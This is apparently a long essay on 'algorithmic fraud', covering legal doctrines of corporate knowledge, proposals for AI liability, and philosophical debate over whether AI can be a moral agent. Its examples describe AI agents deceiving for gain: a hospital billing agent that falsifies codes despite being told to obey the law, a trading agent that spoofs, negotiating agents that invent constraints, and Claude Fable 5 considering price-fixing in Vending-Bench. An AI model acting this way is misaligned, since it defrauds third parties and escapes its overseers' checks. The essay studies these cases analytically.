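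The inference that officials knew a company's announcement was false depends on how the company prepares its announcements. If an AI agent compiled the sales figures and published them without review, a false claim of a million sales would show only that nobody had checked. A gross falsehood is therefore weaker evidence of what officials knew when a company automates more of its public statements.

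### Adding up what employees know

A company can also divide its work so that no employee knows enough to be guilty. Some courts respond by adding together what different employees know, an approach called collective knowledge. The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987), an appeal court ruling about unreported cash withdrawals.

Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more, and left with the cash. The bank did not report these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank,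 and Bownes upheld both the instruction and the conviction. He reasoned that large companies split knowledge into components, so the company knows the sum of those components.

However, to be guilty the bank had to have broken the rule wilfully, as well as known about it. The jury heard that a head teller had deliberately left one withdrawal unreported because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues, who welcome limits on corporate liability, conclude that the conviction seems to have rested on the head teller's intent and not on combining what different employees knew. The opinion does not fully support that conclusion. The same jury acquitted the head teller of aiding the offence, and Bownes also held that the jury could have found the bank wilful because its staff were flagrantly indifferent to their duty.

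*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* reports that most federal appeal circuits have adopted collective knowledge, while Nyquist and colleagues find that it has had little practical effect. They can both be right, because courts that add up employees' knowledge have generally refused to add up their intent. Suppose one employee at the wolf-bite company knows that the product doesn't disinfect anything, and another knows that the advertisement says it does. On the collective view, the company knows that its advertisement is false, but it doesn't follow that the company intends to defraud anyone, since neither employee does.

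In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), the tobacco company Altria Group asked the Supreme Court whether a corporation can have a specific intent to defraud when there is no evidence that any particular individual in it had that intent. The Court declined to hear the case.

False bills to the government raise a similar problem under the False Claims Act, a civil statute that allows triple damages. The Act covers false claims made knowingly, in deliberate ignorance of the truth or in reckless disregard of it. In a 2010 case against the contractor Science Applications International, a federal appeal court refused to let the government prove this state of mind by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *“Collective Knowledge” Rejected*, 2010). But Nyquist and colleagues note that courts have left room for liability where a company's structure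 kept it from learning the relevant facts. A company may have chosen ignorance if it separates its employees so that none of them can learn all the facts.

*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) proposes judging what a company knows partly by "obviousness", meaning how comparable companies would have performed with the same information. This would avoid having to find one employee who knew. It would also bring knowledge close to negligence, because a company could "know" something that nobody in it had noticed.

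Prosecutors might not bring such cases even if the courts allow them. In December 2025, two senior officials at the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. The policy allows exceptions and a later administration could reverse it, but while it lasts, a fraud without a guilty individual is unlikely to lead to criminal charges.

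### The offence of failing to prevent fraud

Under the United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if a person associated with it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients, even if its management had no guilty mind. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. The offence, in force since September 2025, carries an unlimited fine. An organisation counts as large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million.

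The offence of failure to prevent fraud, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, covers fraud by a person associated with an organisation. That person can be an employee, an agent, a subsidiary, or anyone else who performs services for the organisation. An AI sales agent performs services in the everyday sense, but English law does not treat software as a person. Even if a court did so, prosecutors would still have to prove that the software had committed one of the fraud offences that the Act lists. The main one, under the Fraud Act 2006, requires dishonesty and knowledge that a statement is or might be false. Prosecutors therefore need not prove that anyone senior in the company had a guilty mind, but they must prove that the associated person did.

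The offence can still apply to deception by software if a person joins in. Suppose a sales manager discovers that the company's AI agent is inventing test results and leaves it running to meet his target. He is an associated person and may be committing fraud himself. If he is, the company is guilty unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Large companies therefore have a reason to check what their AI agents tell customers, even though an agent's falsehoods alone cannot trigger the offence.

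### A billing agent that nobody told to lie

An article on Mondaq describes a case in which no human is guilty. A hospital in financial trouble uses an AI agent to read its medical records, choose a billing code for each service, and invoice the federal government. The agent's instructions are to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, it determines that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts assigning false codes that make the government overpay.

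This is functional deception because the agent assigns the false codes to raise receipts. As with the car dealer's agent, the business that uses the agent gets the money, so whether this is algorithmic fraud depends on who is treated as the deceiver.

American law makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to defraud a health care programme "knowingly and willfully". Nobody at the hospital did so. The Mondaq article explains that the managers were at worst negligent, which isn't enough for this crime, and that the hospital's own guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. A prosecutor might try to attribute the agent's intent to the hospital, but the agent has no intent in the sense that criminal law normally uses. Even if a court accepted that the agent could have intent, it would be difficult to prove from the workings of an opaque system.

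Collective knowledge doesn't help here either. In the Bank of New England case, employees each knew part of the facts, and the court combined what they knew. At the hospital, no employee knows of any false code, so there is no knowledge to combine. The hospital's computers hold both the true medical records and the false invoices, but the doctrine counts only what employees know.

The example, however, conveniently assumes that nobody noticed anything while the scheme lasted. Suppose the agent adds $60 to each of 5,000 bills. The hospital then receives an extra $300,000 without providing more care. If the finance director sees the increase and decides not to ask about it, a court may infer that he deliberately avoided learning the truth. The government could also sue under the False Claims Act for reckless disregard and, if it won, recover three times its loss, or $900,000, plus penalties.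 The gap in the law is widest when the extra income is too small to attract attention.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when computer programs trade with each other. A fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had left its market almost empty of offers. A trading program belonging to another firm, B2C2, sold ether, a digital currency, for about 250 times its normal price in bitcoin. The program followed a rule that B2C2's programmer had written for a market with no usable prices. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

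The result depended partly on whether B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake. The majority held that because the programs were deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same circumstances, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. He had not written the rule to exploit a mistake, so the trades were binding. One judge dissented, arguing that a human trader would have immediately recognised such prices as an error.

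A court applying the majority's approach to the hospital would probably find no guilty knowledge, because whoever set up the billing agent had told it to obey the law. But *Quoine* was about mistake in contract, not fraud, and its reasoning suits programs that carry out a programmer's rules. Nobody wrote a rule telling the billing agent to falsify codes when money ran short, so a programmer's knowledge is much weaker evidence of what such a system will do.

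### Judging the people who deploy the agent

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. If liability required intention, a company could become immune by using an AI program. To avoid this, they propose objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's actual state of mind. The law can ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can impose a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care or strict liability. In either case, responsibility falls on the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the system.

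The reasonable care standard is easy to apply to the billing case. If one invoice in ten has an inflated code, a clerk who compares 50 randomly chosen invoices with the medical records has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one inflated code. This check costs little, so a hospital that never did it would find it hard to show that it had been careful. Under strict liability, the hospital would have to repay the money even if it had checked.

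Ascribed intention is a less convincing basis for punishment. A hospital that gives a program a financial target could perhaps foresee inflated bills, but presuming that it therefore intended them would treat carelessness as a serious crime. Ayres and Balkin develop their proposal mainly for defamation and copyright, where the usual result is compensation or a court order. For defamation, they compare a language model's false statement to a defective product that many people helped make and that then injures someone.

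Gervais and Nay also want to hold people and companies responsible, but they would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional when this serves a legal purpose. In their view, the system is not a legal person, but its acts could still count as those of its principal, the person or company on whose behalf it acts. The law can attribute intent for contracts or compensation without doing so for crime, whereas legal personhood would bring a whole set of rights and duties.

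Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider five factors: how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. At least three of these support attribution in the billing case. The agent chose its own method under a broad instruction to maximise receipts, its makers may be unable to explain its choices, and Gervais and Nay would accept a lower threshold in settings such as health care.

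Their proposal has to overcome the problem that Posner identified. An employer is normally liable for a wrong that an employee has committed. Deceit is a wrong only if the speaker lacked an honest belief, so if the agent cannot have beliefs, it is unclear what wrong the hospital would be liable for. Gervais and Nay would answer that the law has often constructed intent for practical reasons, as it does for companies. But the American cases on corporate fraud mostly construct a company's intent from the actual intent of some employee, and no employee in the billing case had that intent.

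In criminal law, Gervais and Nay do not attribute a guilty mind to a machine, because it cannot be punished, deterred or shamed. They look instead at whether people knew of a serious risk when they deployed it. To show that such risks are foreseeable, they ran 100 simulated negotiations between two AI agents over a software licence. The agents regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. The finding needs independent confirmation, because an AI coding system ran the experiment and first evaluated the results with little human guidance. It does resemble what Andon Labs saw in Vending-Bench.

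Such evidence makes it harder for a company to claim that it could not have expected its agent to lie. In the billing case, it might support a finding that the hospital was reckless. But health care fraud requires knowledge and wilfulness, so legislators would have to create a lesser offence of recklessly deploying a dangerous system. Gervais and Nay suggest offences of this type, but want criminal law to remain a last resort.

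### Using the system's behaviour as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat the AI system as evidence about the people around it. They would use three observable features as proxies: goal-directedness for intent, predictive processing for foresight, and safety architecture for the care its makers took. They then draw a graph of how people, organisations and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among developers, those who adapt or deploy the system, and users.

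An investigator might find in the billing agent's logs that it began to change codes only after it had forecast a shortfall, and that almost every change increased the payment. The investigator could confirm this with experiments that test whether a system's deception is aimed at gain. The logs might also contain the agent's predictions of how much each false code would bring in. The investigator would also look for safeguards, such as a program that compares codes with medical records.

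The third feature is the most informative about human fault. The developer may have been careless if it never built such a safeguard. If the hospital switched one off after its income fell, that would be good evidence that someone there wanted inflated bills. The other two features mainly describe the agent. A system can pursue money by deception, and predict the results accurately, while everyone responsible for it honestly believes that its bills are correct. Mukherjee and Chang intend their framework to trace back to human choices, so evidence about the agent's goal has to be combined with evidence of who set that goal and what they could have expected.

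Developers may have motives the hospital doesn't know about. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer could configure a shopping agent, through instructions hidden from the customer, to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Christina Lee, a law professor whose work it summarises, calls developers with this kind of influence "shadow principals". If the billing agent's developer took a percentage of everything the hospital collected, the developer too would gain from false codes. Under Lee's proposal, courts could adapt duties such as loyalty to account for developers, who don't fit the existing categories of agency law.

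### What an honest agent would have told the hospital

Agency law deals with people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and employees. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines it with economists' work on why it is hard to control someone who knows more than the person instructing them. In Kolt's example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, what the agent has to report, or when it must ask for consent.

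Human agents owe their principals a duty of honesty, which includes passing on information they know the principal would want. If the billing agent had to meet that standard, it would have to tell the hospital that it was assigning false codes. The hospital could then stop it. If managers let it continue, they would have the guilty knowledge that is missing from the prosecution's case, and the ordinary law of fraud would apply to them.

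But the duty protects the hospital, and the victim is the government. An agent that raises the hospital's income by lying to others may even seem loyal. Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on software. A clerk who falsifies bills risks losing her job, but that threat may not deter an AI agent. Supervisors may also be unable to follow decisions that the agent makes quickly and cannot explain.

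Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors want to give AI agents themselves a duty to obey the law, without making them legal persons. According to The Regulatory Review, they want developers to build agents for high-stakes uses that refuse illegal acts even when these would benefit the principal. Such an agent would not have falsified the bills. But the billing agent did so despite an instruction to avoid breaking the law, so the proposal depends on developers finding a more reliable method.

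The Mondaq article gives another example of how obedience can fail. A small firm programs its trading agent not to break securities law, but the agent has learned from an edition of the US statutes that predates the explicit ban on "spoofing" (placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders). It concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. Maarten Herbosch, another scholar in The Regulatory Review's survey, would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. That would suit this case well, because somebody supplied outdated statutes, but it would suit the billing agent less well, unless someone could trace its false codes to a fault in its training data.

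### Where courts and legislatures stand

Mukherjee and Chang write that an AI system is currently property, has no duties, and therefore "incurs no direct liability". A victim can't name it as a defendant. Prosecutors couldn't charge the software either after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. They found no basis for charging the company and later charged the safety driver. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame may fall in this way on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had.

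Courts have said little about AI agents that deceive for money. The recent American cases that Gervais and Nay rely on concern a chatbot's alleged part in a death and a platform's recommendations. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a claim over a careless answer from the airline's chatbot, which the airline had suggested was responsible for its own actions.

California has now ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute other points, such as whether the harm was foreseeable. If a private insurer sued a Californian hospital over inflated bills, the hospital could not defend itself by arguing that its AI agent had acted autonomously. But an insurer suing for deceit would still have to prove that someone did not honestly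 believe the bills were accurate.

The Regulatory Review reports that US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in 2026. The bill would require consumer-facing AI agents to have documented, limited and revocable authorisation from their users and to keep records of what they did. Such records could help show who had authorised a deceptive agent and what it had tried to achieve. Gervais and Nay note that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made causation easier to prove in claims about AI.

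If an AI agent kept its takings, its victim might not find a company that had profited. Mukherjee and Chang point to a similar problem in Roman law, where slaves could trade using a fund called a *peculium* although they were not legal persons. A master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but for other dealings connected with the fund he was liable only up to its value. If a modern court applied that limit to an AI agent that had cheated a supplier of $25,000 and had $10,000 in its account, the supplier would lose $15,000.

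American company law may already allow a comparable arrangement. According to Gervais and Nay, several states let an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is a legal person, so a cheated supplier could sue it, but its owners would not normally have to pay its debts. If the company had no employees, a claim for deceit would also face Posner's problem, because the court would have nobody whose knowledge it could attribute to the company.

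## Should it be called fraud if the deceiver cannot be blamed?

People who call a deception fraud normally mean both that it wronged the victim and that the deceiver deserves blame. A supplier who loses money to an AI agent with no employees behind it may be able to claim only the first. Whether "fraud" is still the right word depends on whether a deception can wrong someone when nobody deserves blame for it, and on what people use the word for.

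### Wrongs without guilty people

Of the two dealers who sold cars with false odometer readings, only one knew the readings were false. Both buyers overpaid, and neither consented to the deal she actually got. The dealer who didn't know deserves no blame for the sale, but his buyer should still get her money back. If he learns the truth and refuses to return it, he wrongs her.

It is harder to say whether the sale itself wronged her. Perhaps he wronged her by promising one thing and delivering another, but has an excuse. Or perhaps nobody can breach a duty by being wrong about something he couldn't have known, in which case the sale only harmed her and the wrong began with the refusal. Either way, her claim to the money rests on her consent and her loss, so she doesn't have to show that he is guilty of anything.

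Consent seems to matter more than financial loss. A buyer who refuses to buy from car dealers might unknowingly buy from one who poses as a private owner. Even if the car is worth what she paid, she can reasonably complain that he bypassed a decision that was hers to make.

A loss that nobody is answerable for is a harm but not a wrong. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, points out that hurricanes cause harm without any agency. If a storm wrecks a car, the owner loses money, but the storm cannot owe her anything. The innocent dealer does owe his buyer something, because he can understand her complaint and act on it. So a wrong seems to require someone who can owe the victim a duty, but that person need not deserve blame.

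By this standard, a predatory firefly harms the male it eats but doesn't wrong him. The company that sold the wolf-bite product wronged its customer, even if every employee was honest, because a company can owe its customers a duty to check health claims. An AI agent that keeps its own takings is the difficult case. If it can't owe anyone a duty, it only harms the supplier it cheats, although whoever released it may have wronged her by taking too little care. She also has a moral claim to the money, because she never validly agreed to give it up.

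### Moral zombies

Véliz argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they can't feel. She adapts the philosophical idea of a zombie to describe a "moral zombie", which would give to charity and betray its friends as people do but feel no sympathy or guilt. She thinks current algorithms are close to this, since they already influence who gets hired or jailed, and she sees too little evidence that they feel anything.

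In her view, a moral agent must be answerable to others for what it does, so that it can properly be praised or blamed. To be answerable, it must be able to act for moral reasons, and a consideration is a reason for an agent only if the agent cares about it. Caring requires sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. A robot that carries someone's heavy shopping may be doing the right thing, but it isn't doing it to spare that person strain. It doesn't know what strain feels like and has no wish to relieve it, so it is only following an instruction.

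One of her examples is close to fraud. For-profit colleges in the United States sell expensive degrees that, according to research she cites, do no more for a person's job prospects than skipping college. Algorithms find likely customers by looking for people in the poorest areas who have clicked on payday loan advertisements. We can blame a human recruiter who stays in the job, because he can ask himself whether it is right to prey on such people and he can resign, while an algorithm can do neither.

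Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that artificial agents can be moral agents without having minds. As Véliz explains, they distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but responsible only if it also had the right mental states. The hospital's billing agent, which falsified codes to raise income, would be accountable for the overcharging but not responsible for it. Véliz answers that being a moral agent means being responsible for one's moral actions, so nobody can identify a moral agent without also treating it as open to judgement. She adds that acting without human help is little evidence of moral agency, since tornadoes also do so.

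This disagreement is smaller than it looks. An investigator can use accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense to identify which system to stop or repair, and Véliz has no reason to object to that. But this kind of accountability doesn't justify resentment or punishment, which most people have in mind when they want a fraudster held accountable.

### Could something that feels nothing act for moral reasons?

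Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, presents a harder challenge. Semler accepts that moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons, and denies only that this requires consciousness. The argument goes through four capacities that a moral agent needs:

- Action: agents act on beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these have no feeling attached. Somebody can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any particular experience.
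- Moral concepts: a being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what they do.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons: a man choosing his way home must notice that the quicker route would injure a bystander, count this against the route, and be able to change his plans because of it.
- Moral understanding: an agent shows this by explaining why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to similar cases.

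Véliz holds that an agent must feel the pull of a reason before that reason can change what it does. Semler grants that feelings help people notice moral problems and respond quickly, but observes that people also make moral decisions without them, and that fear and self-interest often lead people to decide badly. If a clerk refuses to falsify a bill because it would be wrong, she refuses for a moral reason even if she feels nothing about it that day. But she has felt things on other days, and Véliz could say that her principles depend on this. Semler needs the stronger claim that an agent that had never felt anything could also refuse for a moral reason.

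The example of psychopaths leaves the question open. Véliz cites them as intelligent people who can't appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions. Semler replies that they may understand morality and ignore it, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones.

Semler doesn't claim that any existing AI system meets the conditions, but researchers could look for signs of them. In Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical but later considered it under another name. It could identify the moral problem, at least in words. To be responsive to moral reasons, it would also have to count the problem against the plan and sometimes drop the plan because of it. Researchers could test this by changing the moral facts of a negotiation while keeping the profit the same, for example by telling the agent that a false quote would ruin the supplier. An agent that lied just as often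 would show little sign of responding to moral reasons. If it lied less, researchers would still have to check that it wasn't responding to a greater risk of being caught.

This dispute makes no difference for simpler deceivers, such as fireflies or sales filters. They have no moral concepts, so they don't meet even Semler's requirements for blame.

Companies are a problem for Véliz's view. As Semler notes, philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit treat corporations as moral agents without assuming corporations are conscious. If a company can deserve blame although it feels nothing itself, an AI system's lack of feeling may not be enough to excuse it. But a company consists of people, who can feel ashamed of what it did and change how it behaves. Semler acknowledges this difference and doesn't rely on the comparison, which supports blaming the hospital better than it supports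 blaming the hospital's billing agent.

### The responsibility gap

In the hospital example, the billing agent took $300,000 from the government without anyone at the hospital knowing. We would blame a clerk who did this. If the agent can't deserve blame, it seems that nobody deserves the blame the clerk would have received. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Véliz would blame the people who designed, commissioned and supervised the system, because algorithms are tools and people are responsible for the tools they make and manage. Her main worry is that if the public gets used to blaming the system, its makers will escape responsibility and have less reason to be careful.

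She is right about where to look first, but looking there doesn't fully close the gap. The managers gave a program a financial target and never compared its invoices with the medical records. That was careless, but most people would judge it less harshly than deliberately stealing the same sum. Treating the managers as thieves just to close the gap would be unfair.

It may be better to accept that blame doesn't always match the size of a loss. Two drivers can each take their eyes off the road for a second, and only one of them kills somebody. Unlike the drivers, a company using AI can put itself in this position on purpose. If managers learn that unsupervised agents bring in more money, and leave them unsupervised for that reason, we can blame the managers for that choice even if they never hear about a particular lie.

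### Would punishing the system achieve anything?

Véliz calls punishing a robot "mere staging", because locking it in a cell wouldn't deprive it of anything it values. Semler says a nonconscious agent could deserve praise for acting on a moral reason, but concedes that there would be no point in praising it to make it happy. Presumably punishing it to make it suffer would be pointless too.

The case for punishment therefore has to rest mainly on its effects. Dagon, a commenter on Davis's essay, suggests that intent matters in law and morality mostly because it helps predict future risk, and that we could ask directly how much punishment would change an agent's behaviour. An AI agent that seeks profit might respond to fines without feeling anything. If an invented quote gains it $600 and it is caught one time in twenty, a penalty of more than $12,000 (600 ÷ 0.05) would make the lie unprofitable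 on average. But an agent with only $10,000 can expect to lose at most $500, so lying would still be profitable, though the people behind it often have more to lose.

Developers can also change a system's behaviour directly by retraining it or cutting off its access to payments, and calling this punishment would add nothing. A judge has to keep a thief's sentence in proportion to the theft because prison harms the thief. Nobody needs to ask whether a program deserves its retraining, although that question would become serious if evidence emerged that such systems could suffer.

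Punishment also expresses a community's condemnation, which is one reason courts fine companies. A company feels nothing, but the fine affects the people who own and run it, and they can understand why they are paying. Software contains no such people, so punishing the software alone would reach nobody who could understand the condemnation. It might also draw attention away from the people responsible, as Véliz fears.

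### The dispute over "lie inflation"

Even someone who agrees that a system can't deserve blame may want to call its conduct fraud, but other people may hear an accusation. Writers on LessWrong had argued about this problem a year before Davis published his definition. In July 2019, Jessica Taylor published *The AI Timelines Scam*, which argued that various pressures were leading people to underestimate how long advanced AI would take. Milan_Griffes (2019) shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with a passage on what such forecasters might gain. If others are about to build dangerous AI, people who promise to build it safely first can claim a moral right to resources. Such forecasts would be algorithmic fraud if they misled people and persisted because they attracted money.

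The blogger Scott Alexander objected that "scam" was the wrong word for the honest reports of people whose reasoning is biased. In *Against Lie Inflation*, he developed the point by arguing that everyone is biased about something, so if bias counts as lying, the word no longer distinguishes liars from anyone else. He added that people may listen when told they are biased, but get angry and defensive when called liars. Accusers can also show that someone is a "liar" in the wide sense and then treat him as guilty in the narrow one. Alexander compared this to redefining "murderer" as anyone who drinks Coke, then demanding that Alice, who drinks it, be punished as a murderer.

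Taylor answered that she didn't know how consciously Bernie Madoff, who ran a famous pyramid scheme, had lied, but that such schemes work the same way regardless. Investors do lose their money either way, but this doesn't help justify calling the forecasts a scam, because a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. Six years later, a participant in the discussion wrote that the enthusiasts had been broadly right in 2019 that people underrated AI. If the forecasts made people's beliefs more accurate, they were not algorithmic fraud, even if the forecasters gained from them.

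Ordinary usage of "lie" may fall between Alexander's and Taylor's. A commenter recalled telling people "10 minutes" when something was going to take 20. Sometimes the commenter hadn't thought of this as lying but would immediately have said 20 if asked privately with nothing at stake. The commenter expected most people to call this a lie. At other times the commenter would still have said 10 when asked privately, and would have noticed the optimism only by going back over the estimate. The commenter thought most people would not call that a lie. If that is right, whether people call a false statement a lie depends on how easily the speaker could have told the truth. "Lie" would then cover a little more than conscious deception but much less than algorithmic deception.

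Davis defended the wider use of such words, with reservations. He pointed out that switching between meanings can also protect the guilty, who may pass off their lies as bias. He quoted Ruby Bloom's account of a workplace where staff told clients that a product already had features it lacked, and invited them to join an "existing" test programme that had no participants yet. Bloom thought the staff had persuaded themselves that they weren't lying. Davis also argued that self-serving bias responds to incentives, so blame can discourage it. Blame can therefore be useful even when the bias is unconscious, but only if its target can notice it and adjust. The staff at Bloom's company could do so, but blame would have a lasting effect on a language model mainly if its developers used the complaints to retrain it.

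Davis mainly argued that the social consequences of a definition are irrelevant, because descriptions should fit the facts. Alexander replied that people design languages for a purpose, as they design programming languages. If programs keep crashing because people forget a required semicolon at the end of a line, that is a good reason to change the rule. In a later comment on Davis's essay, gjm similarly argued that if short descriptions were all that mattered, we should remove every redundancy from our language, but then errors would do more damage and the language would probably be harder to learn.

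Alexander and gjm have the better argument here. Whether the wolf-bite advertisement sold because it misled people is a question of fact, however gently we word it. But the facts don't determine whether one word should cover both that advertisement and a deliberate swindle. Davis himself wrote in 2019 that he preferred words like "misleading", and tended to frown on "fraud" and "scam" where intent was hard to establish.

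### Does the word "algorithmic" help?

By 2020, Davis was using the term "algorithmic fraud" for cases without conscious intent. Viliam objected that on this account a man with white skin "intends" to get vitamin D. He also asked over what period a system has to keep pursuing its goal. If the atmosphere changed and the man's distant descendants evolved a different skin colour, would that show that he had intended to keep absorbing vitamin D? His other worry was that an inattentive reader would take "intent" in its usual sense. One reply is that talk of intent is appropriate only where it makes behaviour much simpler to describe. This answers the skin colour objection, over any period, but doesn't stop an inattentive reader from misunderstanding the word.

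The marker helps in careful writing, but speakers can easily drop it and switch between meanings, as Alexander feared. In a quarrel that Davis invents, one person shouts "Liar!", the other protests that he believes what he is saying, and only then does the accuser explain that he meant an "algorithmic liar".

Davis concedes it is plausible that if people may question one another's unconscious motives, they will make bitter accusations that are hard to disprove, and that words like "fraud" may never have a stable meaning separate from who deserves punishment. Yet he writes that he is "not allowed to care" about such harm when he chooses a description. One commenter read this as sarcasm, but gjm doubted it because Davis had argued for a similar position elsewhere. Nathaniel Monson answered that a person can be honest with himself about which description is shortest and still use a longer one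 in public, and that insisting on the shortest could damage a group's ability to reason.

Hard-to-disprove accusations are mainly a danger to people, because nobody can rerun a colleague's career with the rewards removed. A charge of algorithmic fraud is easier to test, since researchers can rerun an AI agent's negotiation hundreds of times with the price already fixed. A false charge would still hurt the company that sells the software, so the accuser should have to run the test.

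### Protection without a verdict on intent

Soares (2023), in *Enemies vs Malefactors*, proposes that communities defend themselves against people who keep causing harm, without first deciding whether they mean to. One of his examples is Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur with close ties to the effective altruism movement, whom a jury convicted of fraud later that year. Some people thought he had cynically exploited the movement, while others thought he had recklessly tried to do good. Soares doubts that the two are so distinct, because people who exploit a community usually tell themselves that their conduct is justified. He reserves "enemy" for someone with conscious ill will and suggests "malefactor" for anyone with a pattern of harmful effects. He considers debates about malice mostly recreation, though he accepts that the answer may matter to courts.

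A commenter gives the example of a colleague who kept hurting people while trying to help them think more rationally. Each time the colleague corrected one mistake, they caused a new kind of harm, until it made sense to ask the colleague to stop. Commenting on the same essay, Davis connected Soares's idea with algorithmic intent, his term for what causes "mistakes" that resist correction and keep benefiting the person who makes them. "Malefactor" covers more people than "algorithmic fraudster", because a dangerously incompetent colleague may gain nothing from the harm.

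Ignoring what someone was thinking can be a mistake, though. Another commenter used to race bicycles with a man who accepted a drink from a rider on another team and then threw the half-full bottle into a ditch. The official who could have removed him from his team talked to him first and found that he had badly misunderstood the customs of the sport. The man behaved much better afterwards. Other commenters warned of witch hunts. Soares admits he doesn't know how to strengthen a community's defences without hurting innocent people.

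These harms are smaller with software. If a purchasing agent keeps inventing quotes, a café can suspend it without being unfair to it, and investigate the cause later. If the suspension was unnecessary, the café loses some convenience and perhaps some money, but nobody loses a reputation or a place on a team.

Sometimes it makes more sense to warn people about a process than about a culprit. Hoffman (2019) argues that raising an alarm about a blatant liar is appropriate when bad actors are occasional. Where self-serving reasoning spreads from person to person, he recommends criticising the procedures and ideas behind it, because too many alarms about individuals make people stop listening. The wolf-bite advertisement calls for a warning about the process, since there may be no liar to find. Other companies could learn from such a warning that selecting advertisements by sales, without checking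 whether they are true, tends to favour profitable falsehoods.

### What people use the word for

People call something fraud for several purposes, and only some of these require a deceiver who deserves blame.

| Purpose | What has to be true | Does it need a blameworthy deceiver? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting more deception | The false signal persists because it pays | No |
| Protecting possible victims | Further harm is likely enough to justify precautions | No |
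| Compensating a victim | She lost something through a false signal, and someone holds the gain or should have prevented the loss | No |
| Condemning a practice | It misleads people for gain, and somebody could change it | No |
| Condemning the deceiver | It could have responded to moral reasons and didn't | Yes |
| Punishing the deceiver | It deserves to lose something that it values | Yes |

Davis's definition is most useful for prediction. When we say that an agent commits algorithmic fraud, we predict that its errors will keep bringing in money and that correcting one error may produce another. A buyer can use that prediction whether or not the agent feels anything. Another essay from the same circle, *on lies and liars*, similarly uses "liar" for someone with a particular pattern of behaviour rather than a particular intention.

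Compensation doesn't require the word "fraud", since the law already orders repayment in many cases without calling anyone a fraudster. We can also condemn the practice of choosing advertisements by sales alone, and ask the company to stop, without deciding that anyone there is wicked. Condemning the sales filter itself would make no sense, and to condemn a language model we would need much better evidence that it can act for moral reasons. Punishment is even harder to justify, because a system that met Semler's conditions for responsibility might still have nothing to lose that mattered to it.

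"Algorithmic fraud" is therefore a reasonable term among readers who know the definition and won't take it as a call for punishment. For other audiences, it is safer to describe the behavior. If a supplier hears that a café's purchasing agent keeps inventing competitors' quotes because this gets it lower prices, she knows to check the next quote. Calling the behavior fraud may also lead her to conclude that the café's owner is dishonest.
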